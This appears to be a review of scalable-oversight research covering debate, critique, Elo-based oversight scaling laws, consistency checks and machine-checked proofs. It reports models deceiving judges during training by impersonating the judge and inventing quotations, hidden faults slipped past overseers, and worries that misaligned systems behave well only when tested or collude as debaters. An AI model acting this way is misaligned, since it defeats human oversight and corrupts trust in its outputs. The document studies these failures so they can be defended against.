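In a 2024 study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with model judges on mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

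Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, so neither has to defend an assigned answer. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic.

The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

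| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

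The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant, although the first of them fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The coding pair with the widest gap in problem-solving ability gained nothing, so a wide gap was not enough to produce a gain.

Elasky and colleagues explain the results with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just noting them. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show whether either one matters by itself. All the judges were also models.

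Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with fewer resources.

Carro and colleagues tested debate using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and 507 non-experts as judges. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical topics. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

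The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so the final difference of 8.9 points has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and its final score is not clearly above 50%.

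Combining several people's verdicts worked better. The accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The model judges mostly knew the answers already. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but none of the other four commercial models improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that weaker models can replace human judges in debate.

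### Judges who know what the model thinks

Most debate experiments hide which answer the model would have given, but in practice an overseer often knows that answer before checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested what happens when people also know that the model is usually right.

Each of the 192 people in their first experiment answered four questions with two options each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. People chose an answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

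People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the other half 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase the overall gain. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate.

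The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy, using model judges. It also found that debate helped on questions the model got wrong, but these judges were less accurate with debate when the model was right.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that defends a false answer without contradicting itself.

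The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For one question, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 recommended the version with *klaku*, on the grounds that *krixa* in the other version means "scream". The freelancers then researched each question for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of *klaku*.

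The lists did not help. People who received them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, perhaps because they took each detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so seeing them may have held back the best participants while helping the weakest. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

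Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The 2026 experiments described above do not provide one, because Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer, and Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy but no human judges.

### Is it easier to judge a critique?

Judging an answer can be as hard as producing it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether people find it easier to judge a critique of an answer than the answer itself, and easier still to judge a critique of that critique.

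In their experiments, a critic reads two people's answers to a question, explains which reasoning is sound and gives a final answer. A second-level critic reads the same two answers and two critiques of them, and so on. The annotators were 32 graduates, and each task had 64 multiple-choice questions. Because each level builds on earlier work, the researchers also tried taking a majority vote among first-level critics, using about the same total effort as one second-level critique.

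| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but the second level beat the vote by only 1.6 points on average, or one question in 64. The extra work therefore explains most of the improvement from the first level to the second. The second level was faster than the first on four tasks but slightly slower on mathematics.

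People scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B on hard mathematics questions when they judged the model's work. People scored 43.8% alone, and the model scored 63.3%. People scored 68.8% when they saw two of the model's answers, 70.3% when they also saw its critiques, and 65.6% with another level of critiques. Each task had 64 questions, so the differences among the scores above 60% amount to a few questions, and no other study described here repeats the experiment.

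Models gained little from criticising themselves. Wen and colleagues gave model critics one correct and one wrong answer to questions that the models often got wrong. Qwen2.5-14B then answered correctly 55.5% of the time and Gemma2-9B 42.3%. When both answers were wrong, Qwen reached the correct answer in only 1.1% of cases. These models are small by current standards, but the result is a reason to check that critics can find errors before adding levels of critique.

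### Finding the actual error

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. If a critic objects to a correct step and the judge believes it, the verdict counts as correct even though nobody has found the mistake. *FindTheFlaws* records what is wrong with each flawed solution, so researchers can detect these cases.

Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Models made the medical errors while answering questions. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions. Models inserted errors into the mathematics solutions, and people reviewed them. For law, surgery and Lojban, experts marked more than 4,000 individual sentences as correct or flawed and explained the errors.

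Recchia and colleagues asked eight models whether a solution or sentence was flawed and, if so, what the error was. A Claude model compared their explanations with the experts'. The table shows the best model's score on each task beside the human score, where there is one. The first score is an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

| Subject | Spotting flaws: model | Spotting flaws: human | Naming the error: model | Naming the error: human |
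|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |

The human score for medicine comes from a single clinician, while the one for surgery is a majority vote of three, so the medicine comparison probably overstates how well the model does against humans. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed science solutions but worse at naming the error. A benchmark that recorded only verdicts would have scored the two models about the same.

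The hardest test used arguments with the correct verdict on whether a program works but a faulty reason for it. The best model found the fault in 40% of them and human programmers in 26%. The programmers often disagreed with each other, so some of these cases may be ambiguous. All these scores are for models and people working alone. They show which models could serve as judge or critic in an experiment, but they don't measure whether a critique would help the judge.

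### Training models to debate

The experiments described so far used debate or critique to help with individual verdicts, but a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used debate in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems without access to the correct answers, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

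The baseline model soon learned to deceive the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the baseline's peak. Debate's stability matters more than its two-point higher peak, because developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

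Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply to the critique restored much of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them during judging.

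The critic could be right and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and also found that debate training improved accuracy, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the model. Only one of the two studies found protection against deceiving the judge, and both used mathematics and model judges.

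### Errors hidden in long arguments

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point out the flaw in a false argument. The obfuscated-arguments objection is that a dishonest debater can make the argument so long that nobody can find the flaw in time.

Suppose a false claim rests on 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the claim is false because it contradicts an established result, but not know which step is wrong. If the judge has time to check only one step and picks it at random, the chance of finding the error is 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, the judge sees a detailed argument and an opponent who cannot identify the flaw in it.

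Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low and breaks the corresponding claim down further, until the judge can check what remains.

The estimator can express doubt without locating the error. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the probability that all of them are true is

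$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

The prover could show that one of the sound steps deserves 100%, but this would hardly change the total.

The same calculation would cast doubt on a true claim with 1,000 sound steps. The protocol therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Several independent lines of evidence can meet this condition, but a long chain in which every step is essential may not. The honest side also needs computing power comparable to its opponent's, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model.

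This reply is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and the experiments above tested simpler protocols. Most of those experiments also left little room for obfuscation. Carro and colleagues' debaters had 300 words each, and the law, surgery and Lojban solutions in *FindTheFlaws* are only about 10 to 13 sentences long.

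## Testing oversight beyond human ability

In almost all the experiments so far, somebody knew the right answers, so the results cannot show directly what happens once a system is better than every expert. Researchers can measure how oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens and extrapolate the trend. They can also use tasks where machines already outperform people but a computer or a simple rule can still expose mistakes.

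### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game. One model is the overseer, and the other tries to get past it. They borrow Elo ratings from chess, which convert a difference in skill into a probability of winning. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

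$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model has two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability $g$ as follows:

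$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha (g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play sensibly, and one above $g_2$ plays as well as the game allows. Between these thresholds, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill.

One test of this curve used a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models wrote programs that played each other. Weak models' programs were about equally bad, better models' programs improved steadily, and the gains stopped once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve. The result supports the curve as a description of skill at a simple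 game, but it is only weak evidence about oversight because neither player oversees the other.

### A chain of overseers

If a model is too strong for a trusted model to oversee directly, developers could use a chain of overseers. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate how many steps give the best chance of success.

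In the simplest case, both skills rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let $a$ be the overseer's advantage in rating when both players have the same general ability, and let $D$ be the total gap to bridge. With $n$ equal steps, every opponent is $D/n$ points more able than its overseer, so the overseer's lead is $a - D/n$. All the steps have to succeed, which happens with probability

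$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, the formula gives:

| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 84.9% | 27.0% |

Shorter steps are safer, but more of them are needed, so four is best here. If the overseer has a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches $D \ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. With no advantage, a single step is best, succeeding 1.0% of the time across 800 points, compared with 0.8% for two steps.

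Even the best chain in the table fails two times out of three. Raising its success rate to 99% would take an advantage of about 1,240 points. Engels and colleagues want numerical safety targets for oversight like those in other industries, and cite a US limit for aircraft of one fatality per 100,000 hours.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, although a mistake in one could affect the next. More seriously, it treats a single win as enough to make the stronger model a trusted overseer, but spotting one fault that a model has hidden in a program does not make that model honest. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps, so the full chain remains untested.

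### What four games predict

The study measured skill in four games. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers must find a hidden opponent in their group. In the debate game, the overseer judges which of two debaters is right. In the third game, the overseer tries to spot a fault hidden in a program. The fourth is a role-play in which the overseer tries to keep an AI system under control.

| Game | Overseer's skill as models improve | Opponent's skill as models improve | Predicted success across 400 points |
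|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Hidden faults | rises slightly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Role-play | rises | stays about the same | 9.4% |

The last column uses the best number of steps for each game. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The other games have much lower success rates, but random play almost never wins them.

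The debaters' flat rating is also less encouraging than it looks, because the stronger model argues both sides and so improves the case for both the false answer and the true one. The rating would stay about the same even if judges became easier to persuade.

In the role-play, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided what happened and who won. Stronger opponents did no better than weaker ones, possibly because they used much the same strategies or because Gemini could not recognise a better plan. A benchmark whose referee is weaker than the players could fail to detect improvements in their play.

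Stronger models more often produced hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. Once nearly every attempt works, the steep line should therefore flatten unless models also get better at concealment.

### When the curve bends

Engels and colleagues tested 14 models with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377. A system 400 points stronger than even the weakest of these would be rated 1,503, well above any model they tested. Every figure in the last column of the table is therefore an extrapolation that assumes the fitted lines stay straight.

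The earlier chain shows how much this matters. Suppose the first overseer has a general rating of 1,300 and the final system 2,100, with the same slopes and advantage of 400 as before. The three cases below are identical up to a rating of 1,500, so no experiment on the 14 models could distinguish them.

| What happens above 1,500 | Best chain | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills keep rising | 1,300 → 1,500 → 1,700 → 1,900 → 2,100 | 33% |
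| Overseers stop improving | 1,300 → 1,500 → 2,100 | 18% |
| Their opponents stop improving | 1,300 → 2,100 | 76% |

This kind of bend appeared in the Nim experiment, so it is a realistic possibility. The statistical procedure used to choose between straight and bent curves can't rule out a bend outside the measured range, because it uses only data from within that range.

General ratings have a similar problem because they are based on people's votes, and people may no longer be able to tell which of two answers is better once both are too advanced for them. A 400-point gap would then not mean what it meant among weaker models. Ratings based on problems with checkable answers would avoid this.

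Researchers can at least check how far such trends have held by fitting the lines to only the weaker models and predicting the stronger models' results. They can then publish predictions for models that do not exist yet. If the predictions fail at a gap of 100 points, researchers should not rely on them at a gap of 400.

### Chess and Go

Board games allow direct measurements above human ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) reports that Go programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A sandwiching experiment with Go professionals as the experts would have become obsolete in about a year.

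An experiment can test oversight beyond human ability if it does not rely on human experts. For example, a chess beginner could choose between two moves in a position, with one adviser arguing for the best move and another for a plausible mistake. A long search by an engine much stronger than the advisers supplies the reference answer. Researchers can then replace the advisers with stronger ones, from club level to far above the world champion, while keeping the beginner and the positions the same. If the beginner's accuracy falls towards 50%, the researchers can see how large the skill gap between beginner and advisers is when the protocol stops working.

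In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, no person judged an argument. A test with persuasive advisers would need something to explain the moves, since an ordinary chess engine outputs moves and scores without reasons. If a language model writes the explanations, a failure may come from the model's weak chess rather than the beginner's inability to judge. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, unlike most of the work people want to oversee.

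### Finding errors without the right answer

Sometimes an overseer can prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for answers that break a simple logical rule. They found violations in three areas:

- A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent.
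- GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved back and forth over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve.
- An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the criminal record.

A violation also shows the minimum size of the error. Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 20% in an equivalent one. The true chance is the same in both, so at least one estimate is off by 25 percentage points or more. If the true chance is 45%, both are off by 25 points, and any other value puts one of them further off.

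The same idea can be used to test an overseer. The tester picks pairs of answers that cannot both be right and shows the overseer each answer separately. Whenever the overseer accepts both, at least one verdict is wrong. If this happens in 40 of 100 pairs, at least 40 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 20%. This lower limit holds no matter how far the questions are beyond human ability.

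Passing the checks proves much less. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a probability of 50% satisfies the rule that the chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, but its forecasts are useless. A system whose lies are consistent with one another also passes, and training a system on the checks could make its answers agree without making them more accurate. The rule also has to be right. It is beyond doubt that equivalent chess positions should get the same evaluation, but someone could dispute that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant.

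### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can confirm correct answers as well as expose wrong ones. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in the first section, is one example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Readers have to judge the arguments for those results themselves.

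A person still has to check the formal statement, which is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The conditions require $n$ to be greater than 2 and $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive. If the author forgot the last three, the statement would be false and therefore unprovable, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. Adding a contradictory condition is more dangerous. If the author also required $n < 2$, no number would meet both conditions on $n$, and Lean would accept a short proof that has no bearing on Fermat's problem. An empty input region causes the same failure in policy verification.

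Familiar symbols can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing a number by zero gives 0. A theorem that uses these operations may therefore not mean what a mathematician would expect. The reader also has to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, although software can list these.

The statement is harder to judge in research mathematics. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him about a proof by an internal model. The proof reportedly showed that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. If correct, it would settle one of the Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted,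 Lean-checked proofs on related problems.

A Lean version of such a result must define a solution, its breakdown and a smooth force. If the definition of a smooth force allowed sudden jumps, the theorem could be much easier to prove and might not answer the prize question. Only someone who knows the field would notice the mistake. If an expert needed two hours to check the statement and definitions in each of 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take about 36 forty-hour weeks.

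Proof checkers can also supply a benchmark with reference answers that no person knew beforehand. Researchers could collect statements that a model has proved or disproved in Lean and hide the formal proofs. Debaters would then argue to a judge in ordinary language about whether each statement is true, and the researchers would score the judge's decisions against Lean's results. Another test could give overseers a theorem in words and a formal version with one condition changed, to find out whether a protocol helps them notice the change. Both tests cover only questions that someone can state formally, and the first covers only those that a model has already settled.

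### Systems that try to mislead

Success on such tests may not carry over to a system that is trying to mislead its overseers. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current alignment plans, and Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the prover-estimator protocol described earlier, debated scalable oversight (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning superhuman AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

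*The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that superhuman AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. If so, a good benchmark result is weak evidence that oversight works. A system with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well while researchers test it, and two debaters with a shared interest in deceiving the judge could cooperate instead of exposing each other. Engels and colleagues leave such collusion out of their debate game.

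The case for debate relies on rules under which honest arguments win, so rewarding a model only for winning also gives it an incentive to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, including Irving, 2025) lists what else is necessary for the reward to match what developers want. Training must explore enough of the model's possible strategies, the human input must be good, and someone must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Theorems about debate describe the best possible play, which training may not reach.

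In a forum comment written before the debate, Irving acknowledged that oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. If such arguments occurred in 2% of debates and lowered the judge's accuracy in those from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89%. By the sample-size formula in the section on test design, researchers would need about 14,700 judgements in each condition to detect this reliably. If they deliberately collected such arguments, a few dozen would be enough. Irving hopes for datasets of this sort and for more experiments with human participants.

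Machine-checked proof is the least affected by this dispute, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its author's motives. A dishonest author would have to mislead people through the theorem statement or the definitions, or find a fault in the checker. Predictions from the oversight games are affected much more, since the models in those games misled only because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues suggest training models to behave adversarially instead of prompting them, but they could not do this with the many proprietary models in their tests.

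### From benchmarks to practice

AI companies may not be using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier lab doing so. Labs may use the protocols without disclosing it, but then outsiders cannot examine the results. Some of the experiments described earlier came from frontier labs, including the training of a Gemini model through debate, but these were research, not production use.

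Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The drop in comments is consistent with reviewers having less time for each change, though it does not prove that they understand less.

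The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together, those people must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and be familiar with the main findings. If they fail, development that depends on the work stops until they fix the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can have its permission to release anything suspended.

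The auditors need to examine only a sample of projects. If 10% of a lab's projects are not properly understood by anyone, auditing 20 projects at random gives an 88% chance of including at least one of that 10%. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check AI output more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation.

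An audit of this kind cannot extend oversight beyond human ability, because it stops work that the responsible people cannot explain. It also does not require them to explain a model's behavior beyond what is generally known about deep learning. A team that fully understands its training code could therefore pass the audit without knowing whether the resulting model is trying to mislead them.
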